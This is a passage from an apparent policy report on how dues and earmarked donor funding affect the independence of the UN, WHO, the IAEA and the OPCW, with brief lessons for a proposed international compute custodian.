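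Researchers could learn more from sudden changes in donors' priorities. If a new government in a donor country loses interest in a region while conditions there stay the same, an agency guided by need should keep spending its core funds there. If the agency cuts that spending too, the donor's influence probably extends beyond its own gifts.

Spending figures can also make a secretariat look more independent than it is, because they don't show when an official has decided not to publish a criticism. Similarly, a compute custodian's budget would not show that its inspectors had asked a donor's companies fewer questions.

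Such pressure usually leaves no public record, but in 2016 it did. The UN's annual report on children and armed conflict had listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the parties responsible for grave violations against children. According to Daugirdas, Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for UN counterterrorism and humanitarian programmes unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon took the coalition off the list. The Saudi ambassador denied making threats. Ban removed the coalition and explained at a press conference that he had to consider the "very real prospect" that millions of other children would suffer if countries stopped funding UN programmes. Earmarking the money for relief work, which had nothing to do with the report, did not stop it from being used as leverage over the list. Ban had less than seven months left in office, which Daugirdas suggests may have made it easier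 for him to speak openly.

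## The World Health Organization: narrow funding and the loss of its largest donor

WHO advises governments on health, sets standards and coordinates the response to epidemics. Its donors have both underfunded it and influenced what it does. Voluntary contributions pay for most of its work, and in January 2025 its largest donor, the United States, announced that it was leaving. WHO has since lost more than a fifth of its staff.

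### How dues became a small part of WHO's income

Dues made up about three-quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s, according to *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023). Members then froze their dues under zero-growth policies, and voluntary contributions overtook dues in the early 1990s.

| Period | Dues as a share of WHO's income or budget |
|---|---|
| 1970s | about 75% |
| 1990 | 46% |
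| 2010–11 | 25% |
| 2016–17 | 21% |
| 2020–21 | 12% |
| 2024–25 | at most 17% |

The figures for 1990 and 2016–17 come from *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018), and the latest from *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a guide by KFF, an American health policy research group. The figures don't all measure dues against the same total, and estimates for the early years differ. For example, *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation* puts the share from dues at 62% for 1971.

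The low point in 2020–21 partly reflects the Covid-19 pandemic. Members had approved a budget of $5.84 billion, of which dues made up 16%. Emergency gifts then raised the total to $8.0 billion, so the same dues came to only 12% of it.

Donors earmarked about nine-tenths of their gifts to WHO's own programmes in both 2010–11 and 2020–21. WHO tried to attract more flexible funding, with modest results. Gifts tied only to a broad theme grew from $14 million to $480 million, but fully flexible gifts grew only from $235 million to $285 million. In 2021 WHO signed 1,300 separate agreements with donors.

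In January 2017 members considered raising the dues by 10%. IP-Watch's *US Could Agree To Slight Funding Increase At WHO Despite Trump Threats* (2017) reported that the United States refused to support this but could accept a smaller increase. Its delegate pointed out that the country had also given WHO more than $270 million in gifts the year before. Dues rose by about 3% in the next budget.

### Medicines and the unpaid dues of the 1980s

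In 1977 WHO drew up a list of essential medicines, which people should always be able to get at prices they can afford. In *The United States and the World Health Organization*, the historian Brown (2020) writes that the United States refused to pay its dues in 1985 because the latest version of the list went against the interests of American drug companies, and that the refusal caused an immediate financial crisis.

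Records from the time suggest a more general cause. GAO reported that the United States owed about $136 million for 1986 and 1987, and that WHO expected to lose $35 million of it, $27 million because of the Kassebaum amendment and $8 million because of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law. Both laws affected many organizations that had nothing to do with medicines.

Late payment did more damage than either law. By mid-December 1986 the United States had paid none of its $62 million bill for that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Endangering World Health*. The State Department had set aside $46 million but planned to send most of it after October 1987. By July 1987 the debt had reached $118 million, more than three times what WHO expected to lose under the two laws. The State Department had still set aside a larger share of American dues for WHO than for the UN itself, which was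 allotted less than half, and this suggests that Washington was not singling WHO out over medicines.

The drug industry certainly lobbied the American government about WHO. White House files digitized by the Reagan Library (2022) include a December 1985 letter from Gerald Mossinghoff, president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, to his board. WHO had just held a conference on medicines in Nairobi, where campaigners failed to win support for an international code on drug marketing. Mossinghoff thanked the US government for its help "at all levels" and expected it to oppose extra money for WHO's follow-up committees. He listed the industry's successes but did not mention withheld dues. One letter can't settle the matter, and officials who could choose which agencies to pay may have been less willing to help one that drug companies disliked. But Brown's essay cites no document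 for the stronger claim.

In January 1987 Halfdan Mahler, then WHO's director-general, called his own $633 million proposal for 1988–89 a "phantom" budget because he expected much of the money not to arrive (*WHO Executive Board agrees on $633 million budget*). According to Brown, whose account is better supported, WHO then made up the shortage with gifts, which it spent largely as the donors wished.

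### Money for polio, less for preparedness

The Gates Foundation made 640 grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024, worth $5.5 billion. It supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023, more than any government except the United States, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*, a summary of a 2025 study. In an earlier count that ran to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that the foundation had earmarked every grant. In 2020–21 it gave $752 million, equal to nearly four-fifths of the dues owed by all WHO members.

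Almost 60% of the foundation's money, $3.2 billion, went to polio. Strengthening health systems, meaning the clinics, staff and laboratories a country relies on in any epidemic, received $37.4 million. Water and sanitation received $11.8 million, and non-communicable diseases received less than 1% of the total.

WHO's budget has separate segments for polio eradication and emergency operations, and donors readily pay for both. The largest segment, base programmes, covers WHO's continuing work, including much of its preparation for health emergencies. During the pandemic, WHO received about $2.2 billion more than its approved 2020–21 budget. Most of the extra money went to polio and emergency operations, and Iwunna and colleagues found that none went to base programmes. Donors therefore paid generously once an outbreak had begun, but not for the permanent staff who might have helped to contain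 it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's current director-general, complained to its Executive Board: "We throw money at an outbreak, and when it's over, we forget about it."

In 2017 WHO's members noted "with great concern" how much it relied on funding from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership to which it belongs. If polio is eradicated, that funding will end, and WHO could lose people and facilities that it also uses for other work.

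This evidence does not prove that the Gates Foundation overrode WHO's members, who approve the polio segment themselves. Polio is nearly eradicated, but it can return if countries stop vaccinating too soon. Comparing grants with the deaths each disease causes is misleading, since advising a government to tax tobacco costs WHO far less than vaccinating millions of children. The earmarking is better evidence of steering, because members could not have moved any of the $3.2 billion to preparedness. The 2025 study puts much of the blame on the members, who for four decades did not raise dues in line with WHO's needs.

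A shortage of core money can also give outsiders influence in less obvious ways. *The Political Economy of the World Health Organization Model Lists* reports that gifts made up nearly 90% of the budget of the department that maintains the essential medicines list from 2015 to 2018. An official interviewed for the study thought most of the money went to checking the quality of particular products. The department lacked the staff to search systematically for medicines missing from the list, so it depended on outside applicants to propose them, some of whom had conflicts of interest. A compute custodian with too few engineers could similarly come to rely on what applicants tell it about their own systems.

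### Raising dues to half of the base budget

In May 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they cover half of its base budget, by 2028–29 if possible and by 2030–31 at the latest. PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* reports that the members adopted the plan of a working group chaired by a German official, Björn Kümmel. An independent panel on the pandemic had recommended that dues cover two-thirds.

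The plan measures "half" against a fixed reference, the base part of the 2022–23 budget, which was about $4.36 billion. The target is therefore $2,182 million for each two-year budget, however large WHO's actual budget is by then. Members approved a 20% increase for 2024–25 and another for 2026–27:

| Two-year budget | Total dues | Dues without the American 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | $957 million | $746 million |
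| 2024–25 | $1,148 million | $896 million |
| 2026–27 | $1,378 million | $1,075 million |
| Target for 2030–31 | $2,182 million | $1,702 million |

The second increase was nominally worth $229.6 million, according to Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*. Swissinfo expected it to bring in only about $90 million, which matches one year of the increase without the American share. Over two years, the other members will owe about $179 million more than before, but the United States would have owed $303 million had it stayed. So even if all the remaining members pay, WHO will collect less in dues than it billed for 2024–25.

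Members would have to raise dues by about 26% in each of the next two budgets to reach the target by 2030–31. If they also had to replace the American share, each increase would be about 42%.

Dues can cover a larger share of WHO's budget without bringing in more money if the budget shrinks. Dues of $1,378 million would have covered 26% of the $5.3 billion base budget first planned for 2026–27, but they cover 33% of the $4.2 billion that members approved.

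### The United States leaves

President Trump first tried to withdraw the United States from WHO in 2020. In April he suspended American funding while his administration reviewed how WHO had handled the pandemic, and he later began the withdrawal process. President Biden reversed the withdrawal in January 2021. American voluntary contributions fell to $105 million in fiscal 2020 and recovered to $694 million in fiscal 2022. WHO avoided an overall shortage in the meantime because the pandemic brought in record contributions, and Germany became its largest voluntary donor.

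On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ordered another withdrawal and a halt to funding. The United States notified WHO two days later and declared its exit complete on 22 January 2026. For 2022–23 it had contributed about $218 million in dues and $1,065 million in gifts, most of it earmarked, according to *The United States Withdrawal From the World Health Organization*. Even if other members had covered all of its dues, WHO would still have lost more than four-fifths of the American money.

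WHO has questioned whether the United States can complete its withdrawal without paying the dues it owes. Cueto (2025), in *Crisis and uncertainty in global health*, traces the issue to the 1948 resolution in which Congress approved American membership but reserved the right to leave with a year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations for the current year. American dues for 2024–25, at a rate of 22%, were about $126 million a year.

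If the United States had to pay what it owed before it could leave, it is still a member and owes new dues every year. Otherwise, it left in January 2026 and owes a fixed amount. KFF treats it as having left and counts 193 remaining members. WHO cannot force it to pay in either case, and UNESCO's long wait for American arrears suggests the money may not come soon.

WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. WHO (2025) put the cut at 22%, though the rounded figures give 21%. The cut is relative to the earlier plan, not to past spending. Including polio, emergencies and special programmes, the approved budget is $6.2 billion, 9% less than the $6.8 billion for 2024–25.

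The staff cuts were deeper. KFF reports that WHO eliminated almost 3,000 positions, or 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), from Taiwan, cites an internal WHO document obtained by Reuters, according to which WHO lost 2,371 of its 9,401 employees, or 25%, through layoffs and voluntary departures. KFF's figures imply a starting total of more than 13,000, possibly because they include people on contracts that the other count leaves out. WHO also merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. Tedros told his staff that 2025 had been the hardest year in WHO's history.

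### Who has filled the gap

Other donors have not fully replaced the funding from the United States. WHO estimates that it needs $11 billion for its work from 2025 to 2028. It expects about $4 billion from dues, which leaves $7 billion for donors. By March 2026 they had pledged $3.8 billion, a little over half of that.

Some newer donors have a stake in WHO's work. At the Assembly in May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, pledged $57 million, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2025). Drug companies and their foundations supply less than 2% of WHO's gifts. But Iwunna and colleagues calculate that in 2016 they gave more than the governments of Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Central Asia and Eastern Europe combined.

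Donors have also continued to fund polio eradication. In December 2025 they pledged $1.9 billion, including $1.2 billion from the Gates Foundation (Health Policy Watch, *$1.9 Billion in Pledges to Polio Eradication by Gates and Other Donors*, 2025). The foundation's pledge alone was larger than the $1.1 billion that WHO had cut from its plan for base programmes, though not all of the pledge will go to WHO.

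China is now the largest payer of dues, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). It owed $115 million for 2022–23. At the UN rate of just over 20%, it owes about $276 million for 2026–27, mainly because its economy has grown and members have raised the dues. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that China was one of only two countries to oppose the second 20% increase in dues at an Executive Board meeting before the vote.

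China's gifts to WHO remained low in 2025. In 2020, upper-middle-income countries, including China, had 27% of the world's income but provided 3% of governments' gifts.

In May 2025 Vice-Premier Liu Guozhong promised WHO an additional $500 million over five years. WHO's list of pledges gives amounts for countries such as Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar, but marks China's as still to be confirmed. 林 found no public record of any payment by October 2026, though Taiwanese media have reasons to be sceptical of Beijing, and a payment could exist without appearing in a public database. China's diplomats in Geneva have said only that the sum includes dues and support for projects. China's dues alone would come to about $690 million over five years at the 2026–27 level, so China could reach $500 million without giving WHO anything beyond what it already owes.

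China has also nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros, whose second five-year term began in 2022. Paying the most dues brings no extra votes in that election, but it might help Song if other members hope that China will give more under a Chinese director-general.

The United States has used its remaining health spending against WHO. In July 2026 it released $600 million for the vaccine alliance Gavi while cutting WHO off from the alliance's funding, according to *Trump cuts WHO off from Gavi vaccine alliance funding* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026). A donor that has left an organization can therefore keep reducing its funding by attaching conditions to gifts it makes elsewhere. An American proposal in September would also end funding for the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's regional office for the Americas, according to *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO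 Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026).

### Did WHO give way to American pressure?

WHO made its clearest concession in the 1980s, over its budget. Its Executive Board agreed on the 1988–89 budget proposals by consensus, and in April 1987 Senator Kassebaum said that WHO had met the intent of her amendment. Three months later the United States still owed WHO $118 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortchanging World Health*.

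The evidence on medicines is mixed. At Nairobi in 1985 Mahler insisted that WHO should not become a supranational regulator, which was what Washington and the drug companies wanted to hear. WHO also refused to show participants *The Pill Jungle*, a Dutch film that it had helped fund and that the industry considered outrageous. But Mahler may simply have believed that regulation was a matter for governments, and the film had not gone through WHO's normal screening. The industry was not satisfied either. Mossinghoff thought that Mahler wanted too large a role for WHO in advising governments. The Heritage Foundation's *The World Health Assembly Should Get Back to Health* complained that, although WHO had not adopted a marketing code, its staff were pursuing many of the same goals under another name.

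In 1989 the World Health Assembly postponed a decision on admitting the PLO as a member. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Health Agency Averts Crisis, Postpones Its Decision on PLO* reported that the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, accused the United States of "blackmail". It is hard to show that American money decided the outcome, because Western governments also objected that the PLO did not control the territory it claimed, and some feared that Israel would be expelled next.

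American officials have since accused WHO of deferring to China instead. Jim O'Neill, the US deputy health secretary, said it had ignored a warning from Taiwan at the end of 2019 about the outbreak in Wuhan. Even if he is right, money probably wasn't the reason, because China was then a minor donor. But WHO needed China's cooperation to learn about the outbreak, which gave it a reason not to offend China.

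WHO had little chance to bargain with Trump in 2020. On 18 May he gave it 30 days to commit to major improvements, and 11 days later he announced that he was ending the relationship. After the 2025 order, WHO's members went ahead with decisions that Washington opposed. The order had said the United States would not be bound by a new agreement on preparing for pandemics. In May 2025, members voted for the agreement by 124 to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly then formally adopted it by consensus, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) and KFF. WHO's budget and staff cuts may have pleased some of its American critics, but the loss of money is enough to explain them. There is no clear public case from 2025 or 2026 of WHO changing its health advice to win the United States back.

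## Nuclear inspections: dues and donor money at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA resembles a compute custodian more closely than WHO or UNESCO does, because its staff inspect the governments that pay them. Under its safeguards, the agency checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material from power stations, laboratories and fuel plants to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, compare the results with official records, take samples, and leave cameras and seals that would reveal tampering between visits.

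In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field checks, took nearly 1,000 samples and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Members pay about €171 million a year in dues for this work, roughly a twentieth of the UN's regular budget. Donors add equipment, laboratory work and staff, and some care a great deal about what inspectors find, particularly in Iran. In June 2026 the agency's largest payers were behind on their dues, and it had only about two months' cash left.

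### What dues cover and what they leave out

The plan for 2026, set out in the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), adds up to €759 million. Dues cover €442.1 million of it:

| Part of the 2026 plan | Amount | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday work in the regular budget | €436.1 million | Dues |
| Buildings and major equipment in the regular budget | €6.0 million | Dues |
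| Everyday work listed as "unfunded" | €159.4 million | Donors, if the agency can find them |
| Buildings and major equipment listed as "unfunded" | €28.2 million | Donors, if the agency can find them |
| Technical cooperation | €129.1 million | Voluntary contributions |

The "unfunded" items are part of the programme, but dues do not cover them. Excluding technical cooperation, which helps poorer members use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and water management, unfunded items make up 27% of the everyday work and 82% of the spending on buildings and major equipment. So the agency depends on donors much more for its laboratories and instruments than for its salaries.

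If donors paid for everything the plan asks of them, they would supply about 41% of the total. They came fairly close in 2024, when voluntary contributions were €258.6 million out of a total income of €724.1 million, or 36%, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025).

Inspections get the largest share of the dues. Nuclear verification, the budget's name for safeguards work, takes €171.4 million, or 39% of the everyday regular budget. Administration takes €94.6 million, and none of the other four programmes gets more than €49 million. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that nuclear security work, which helps governments protect material from thieves and saboteurs, was still "overly reliant" on money from outside the regular budget. A government has to accept safeguards under a treaty, whereas much of the security work is optional advice and training.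 This may explain why members have been more willing to pay for inspections through their dues.

### Shielding poorer members from the safeguards bill

Safeguards also have their own formula for dues. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) divides the 2026 dues into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. (The total is slightly below the regular budget because the agency also earns a little from other work.)

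The agency calculates each member's base rate from the UN's scale of assessments. The top rate, which the United States pays, is 25% instead of the UN's 22%. To make the rates add up to 100%, the agency multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962, so China's 20.004% becomes 19.24%. On base rates alone, the United States and China together owe 44% of the dues.

Every member pays its full base rate toward the non-safeguards work. For safeguards, members agreed long ago to give poorer countries a discount, called shielding. Many of these countries have few or no nuclear plants and joined mainly for technical help, so they had little reason to pay for inspecting other countries' reactors. The richer "unshielded" members, now 32 of the 180, pay more than their base rates to make up the difference.

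The agency has been phasing out the discount since 2006. It sorted the shielded members into four categories and raised their payments gradually over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years. Three of the categories have reached the full rate. Members in the last one will pay 88% of their base rate toward safeguards in 2026, and their 25-year transition should end in 2032.

A country in that last category with a base rate of 0.1% owes:

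0.001 × €266.6 million + 0.88 × 0.001 × €172.4 million = about €418,300

Without shielding, it would owe about €439,000, so the discount now saves it less than 5%. The agency still classes 122 members as shielded, but many of them no longer get a discount. The cost to unshielded members is also modest. The discount shifts about €2.1 million onto them for every ten percentage points in the discounted countries' combined base rate.

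Shielding made the safeguards system a little more dependent on rich members, but it probably also made inspections easier for poor members to accept. A compute custodian would face a similar choice, since most of its members would have no data centres large enough to need its approval.

### Equipment, laboratories and lent experts

Governments can support safeguards without sending the agency any money. The United States set up the first national support programme in 1977, and about twenty governments and the European Commission now run one. The agency lists what its safeguards department needs, such as a better camera, a faster way to analyse a sample or a training course at a working nuclear plant. It then asks particular governments to take on specific tasks, which they can refuse.

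Donors can steer the IAEA's work less than they can steer WHO's through health grants, because the IAEA's secretariat writes the list of tasks. But the secretariat cannot make any donor accept a task. If governments readily pay for a new detector and none wants to pay to maintain an old database, the detector gets built first.

The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but it also relies on a network of national laboratories in member states to analyse many of the samples that inspectors collect. In one common method, an inspector wipes a surface inside a plant with a small cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium that the plant's declared work would not explain. Governments with advanced weapons programmes tend to have the best equipment for this work, so the agency relies on them even though some are parties to the disputes it has to investigate.

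Some governments also lend the agency staff, known as "cost-free experts", who work at its headquarters for a fixed period while a government pays their salaries. They mostly develop equipment and software or analyse information, and few work as inspectors. The agency gets specialists it could not otherwise afford, such as people who have designed enrichment plants. But the arrangement also gives rich governments another way to influence the secretariat, since poor governments can seldom afford to lend anyone. The UN General Assembly restricted similar staff loans to the UN Secretariat in 1997, after developing countries complained that most of the lent staff came from a few wealthy states.

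Donations can also change quickly. In 2024 the agency's voluntary income fell by €34.3 million, or 12%. Contributions for Ukraine assistance dropped by €23.2 million and those for a cancer-care initiative by €10.6 million, while those for a food programme rose by €6.9 million. That year the agency's wage bill rose by 15%, partly because it had created more donor-funded posts. If a fall like this lasts, the agency has to find new donors for those posts or cut staff.

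### What it cost to monitor Iran

Iran's nuclear agreements gave the agency new inspection work at short notice, and donors paid for most of it at first. In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim deal that limited Iran's enrichment of uranium. Checking the limits required more frequent visits than ordinary safeguards did, and members had already approved a regular budget without money for the extra visits. The agency estimated the cost of the first six months at about €6 million and asked members to donate €5.5 million, and more than a dozen offered to help.

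By August 2015 the agency was spending €800,000 of donated money a month on the interim deal. Yukiya Amano, then its director general, told the board that the money would run out by the end of September. In July, the powers and Iran had signed the full agreement, under which Iran accepted tighter limits for up to 15 years in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council asked the agency to monitor this agreement. The agency's board of 35 governments agreed, but "subject to the availability of funds".

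The agency put the additional cost at €9.2 million a year, about a twentieth of what it now spends on all verification. Donations were to cover all of it in 2016. Congress's auditors reported that year that the agency planned to move somewhat more than half of it into the regular budget from 2017. Dues would then pay for the inspectors and for the wider access that Iran had granted under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. Donors would still have to provide about €4 million a year.

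The donors included the United States, Japan, Australia and several European governments. Canada gave C$3 million in 2014, although it had closed its embassy in Tehran in 2012 and was openly sceptical of a deal. Most of the money came from governments that wanted Iran's programme kept small, since governments with no interest in the matter had no reason to pay. As a result, Iran's rivals and critics were financing the inspections.

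Donors had limited leverage because little money was at stake. After the move to dues, the donated part equaled about 1% of the agency's regular budget, so the agency could probably have replaced it by cutting something else. The inspectors' salaries were also among the costs moved to dues, so if a donor had stopped giving, the agency could still have paid its inspectors and delayed some equipment or analysis.

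The main limit on what inspectors can see in Iran is now access, not money. Iran cut back their access in 2021. After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the agency lost access to the bombed sites, which donor money could not have restored. In February 2026, renewed fighting stopped its field checks in Iran altogether. Its inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant shortly before the June board meeting, but they had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year, according to the IAEA (2026). Rafael Grossi, who succeeded Amano, gave much the same account in November, according to Azernews' *Grossi* (2026).

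### Do donors bias the inspections?

Iran accuses the agency of bias. In 2025 Iranian ministers claimed that a report by Grossi had helped prepare the way for the attacks. But at the board, Iran and Russia have objected mostly on legal and political grounds. Russia's representative backed a joint statement by Russia, Iran and China that called Grossi's June report on Iran legally invalid (Ulyanov, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*). Iran's ambassador referred members to a separate note with Iran's reservations about the contents of the September report (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). The same day, the board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN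 Security Council*).

*Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times by the Australian specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann, argues that donations from outside the regular budget can distort the balance of interests among members, dilute the agency's neutrality and give donors too much influence over its priorities. Both men support the agency, and Tilemann is a former chief of staff to two of its directors general. The column gives no example of a donor changing an inspection.

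The agency has several protections. Its statute forbids staff, including experts whose salaries a government pays, to take instructions from any government. The statute also lets the board decide how to use voluntary contributions, with the approval of the General Conference, where every member has a seat. The agency removes the country's identity from environmental samples before sending them out, normally to more than one laboratory. A laboratory that wanted to help its government would not know which result to falsify, and a second laboratory could expose a false result.

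These protections work better for measurements than for judgments, such as whether an unexplained particle justifies another visit or how much weight to give a tip from a foreign intelligence service. Governments that lend analysts and supply information can influence those judgments without asking anyone to change a result.

Iraq shows the risk of relying on inspectors lent by governments. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN set up a special commission to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. Governments lent the commission most of its experts. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. Iraq had been making similar accusations for years, and they now looked much more credible. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with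 a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. The commission had found and destroyed many weapons, so its links to intelligence services did not make its findings wrong, but those links gave Iraq a strong argument for keeping inspectors out.

The best-known evidence against the IAEA itself is an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published. In it, American diplomats reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on important decisions, including senior appointments and Iran. He was about to take office after a close election in which the United States had supported him. The cable suggests that a large member can influence an agency by helping to choose its leader. It does not show that donations mattered, and Amano, as a newly elected official, had reason to flatter the agency's largest funder.

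The agency has also contradicted the United States, one of its funders, when the stakes were high. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Bush administration had used the claim to argue for war. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei but gave up when other members would not support it.

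The Iran deal was a second and longer test. President Trump wanted to leave it, and a finding that Iran was cheating would have given him a justification. In August 2017 Nikki Haley, his ambassador to the UN, travelled to Vienna to question the agency about access to Iranian military sites. Until mid-2019, more than a year after the United States had left, the agency kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits. In July 2019 it reported that Iran had exceeded them, which European donors trying to save the deal did not want to hear.

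These cases are fairly strong evidence that funders have not been able to buy the agency's conclusions, but weaker evidence that funders do not influence which questions it pursues. Iran had concealed nuclear work, so it would have attracted heavy scrutiny however the agency was funded. To find out whether donors add to the scrutiny, one would have to compare Iran with a country that had done the same things but did not worry donors, and there is no good match.

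Inspected governments can also influence inspectors, for example by refusing to accept particular people. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The designers of a compute custodian would have to guard against this as well as against donor influence.

The IAEA's good record against its largest funders might not carry over to a compute custodian. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency inspects only the civilian sites they choose to offer. They pay for almost half of a system that mostly inspects other countries, and would gain little at home from weakening it. Many of a compute custodian's most important inspections, however, would probably take place in those two countries.

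### Two months of cash

The agency was already short of cash in September 2023, when members owed it more than €200 million. Grossi told the board that he would be unable to pay salaries in a month's time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. He said 44% of members were in arrears, including major donors, and that the only comparable crisis had been in 1995. He also thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month, which probably means the United States let it borrow from American money given for another purpose.

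Members then paid up, and the agency collected 97% of the dues for 2024. The improvement lasted about a year:

| Date | Dues and cash |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | More than €200 million unpaid; about a month's cash left |
| End of 2024 | €48.8 million unpaid, equal to 11.5% of the year's dues |
| November 2025 | "Serious liquidity situation" because of late payments |
| End of 2025 | €124.2 million unpaid, nearly a third of the year's dues |
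| June 2026 | More than half of members have not paid; cash until mid-August |

In November 2025 the EU (2025) told the board that all its member states had paid their dues in full, so other countries must have owed almost all of the €124.2 million still unpaid at the end of the year. That is slightly more than the United States' annual dues, which are at least €110 million. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented.

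The agency spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025 despite the missing money. That was good for the inspections, but it left the agency with no savings from unfinished work at the start of 2026. The UN Secretariat responded to its own shortage by leaving much more of its approved programme undone.

Meanwhile the budget was shrinking in real terms. For 2026–27 the secretariat had proposed zero real growth, which would have added 3.8% a year to cover rising prices. Members insisted on zero nominal growth, the stricter of the two policies that large payers have long pressed on UN bodies. The difference is €51 million over two years, about €17 million in the first and €34 million in the second as inflation accumulates. The agency found €4.4 million of efficiencies over the same period, less than a tenth of the gap.

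The amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high and still growing, and the agency cannot turn away a country that builds a new reactor. In May 2026, EU members warned that repeated budgets of this kind were real cuts and could not continue indefinitely without affecting the programme, but they then supported another one for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus".

On 8 June Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU's statement at that meeting, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), noted that the members that had not paid included those with the largest bills. Carlson and Tilemann name the United States and China, which they say account for 45% of the budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time.

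A rough calculation suggests that the United States and China could explain the June deadline by themselves. The agency spends about €36 million a month from its regular budget. The other 178 members owe about €241 million for 2026, enough to keep it running until late July. If they had all paid and the United States and China had not, the money would have run out around mid-August, assuming some reserves or old debts came in. Many small members had not paid either, but their bills are too small to make much difference.

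At the end of 2024 the agency held €931.4 million in cash and investments, more than two years' worth of dues. Much of this was in funds for donors' projects, technical cooperation and special purposes such as the agency's reserve of reactor fuel, and the agency could not simply spend it on inspectors' salaries. An organization can therefore hold large balances and still be close to missing its payroll, and additional earmarked gifts increase the total without making the payroll any safer.

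The secretariat has asked members to enlarge its working capital fund, the reserve that covers late dues, to about €37 million, or one month of the regular budget. The EU supports the idea, but members will not discuss the details until 2027. Because the agency already has a smaller fund, the increase would have put off the mid-August deadline by less than a month.

### After the deadline

The agency did not stop work in August. Its board met and voted in September, and about 1,000 people attended its safeguards symposium in Vienna in November. Late payments from member states, delays in paying its own bills, or both must have kept it operating after the deadline. The underlying problem remained, and on 9 September Carlson and Tilemann still wrote of an "ongoing financial crisis".

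Carlson and Tilemann describe the late payments as "bullying behaviour". That may be too strong, since both countries also pay the UN late and so didn't need a complaint about nuclear inspections to fall behind. But an agency waiting for money from two governments will be careful around both, whether or not they intend it. Members lose their vote at the agency once they are more than two years in arrears. Carlson and Tilemann think this penalty has so far been enough to prevent very long defaults, but it does nothing about a payment that arrives ten months late.

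In September 2025, the US State Department planned to pay the rest of its IAEA bill in full. A year later, Stricker (2026) reported in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the United States was limiting its funding for both the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate. Stricker works for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. She points out that the State Department had identified both agencies as directly advancing American security and economic interests.

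More is known about the second agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that governments have destroyed their chemical weapons. By mid-October the United States had paid about a fifth of its 2026 dues, according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report. The State Department told the Post that it supported the OPCW's mission but was continually assessing whether the OPCW spent US taxpayers' money responsibly.

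In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that unpaid American dues were largely responsible. The figures are consistent with this. If the United States owes 22% of the budget, as it does at the UN, four-fifths of its bill is about €14.6 million, or 70% of the missing money.

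The OPCW may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria for lack of money. Syria's new government promised in December 2024 to get rid of any chemical weapons left from the Assad era, so inspectors have a cooperative host and weapons to destroy. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, argues that the halt in American funding puts critical work at risk.

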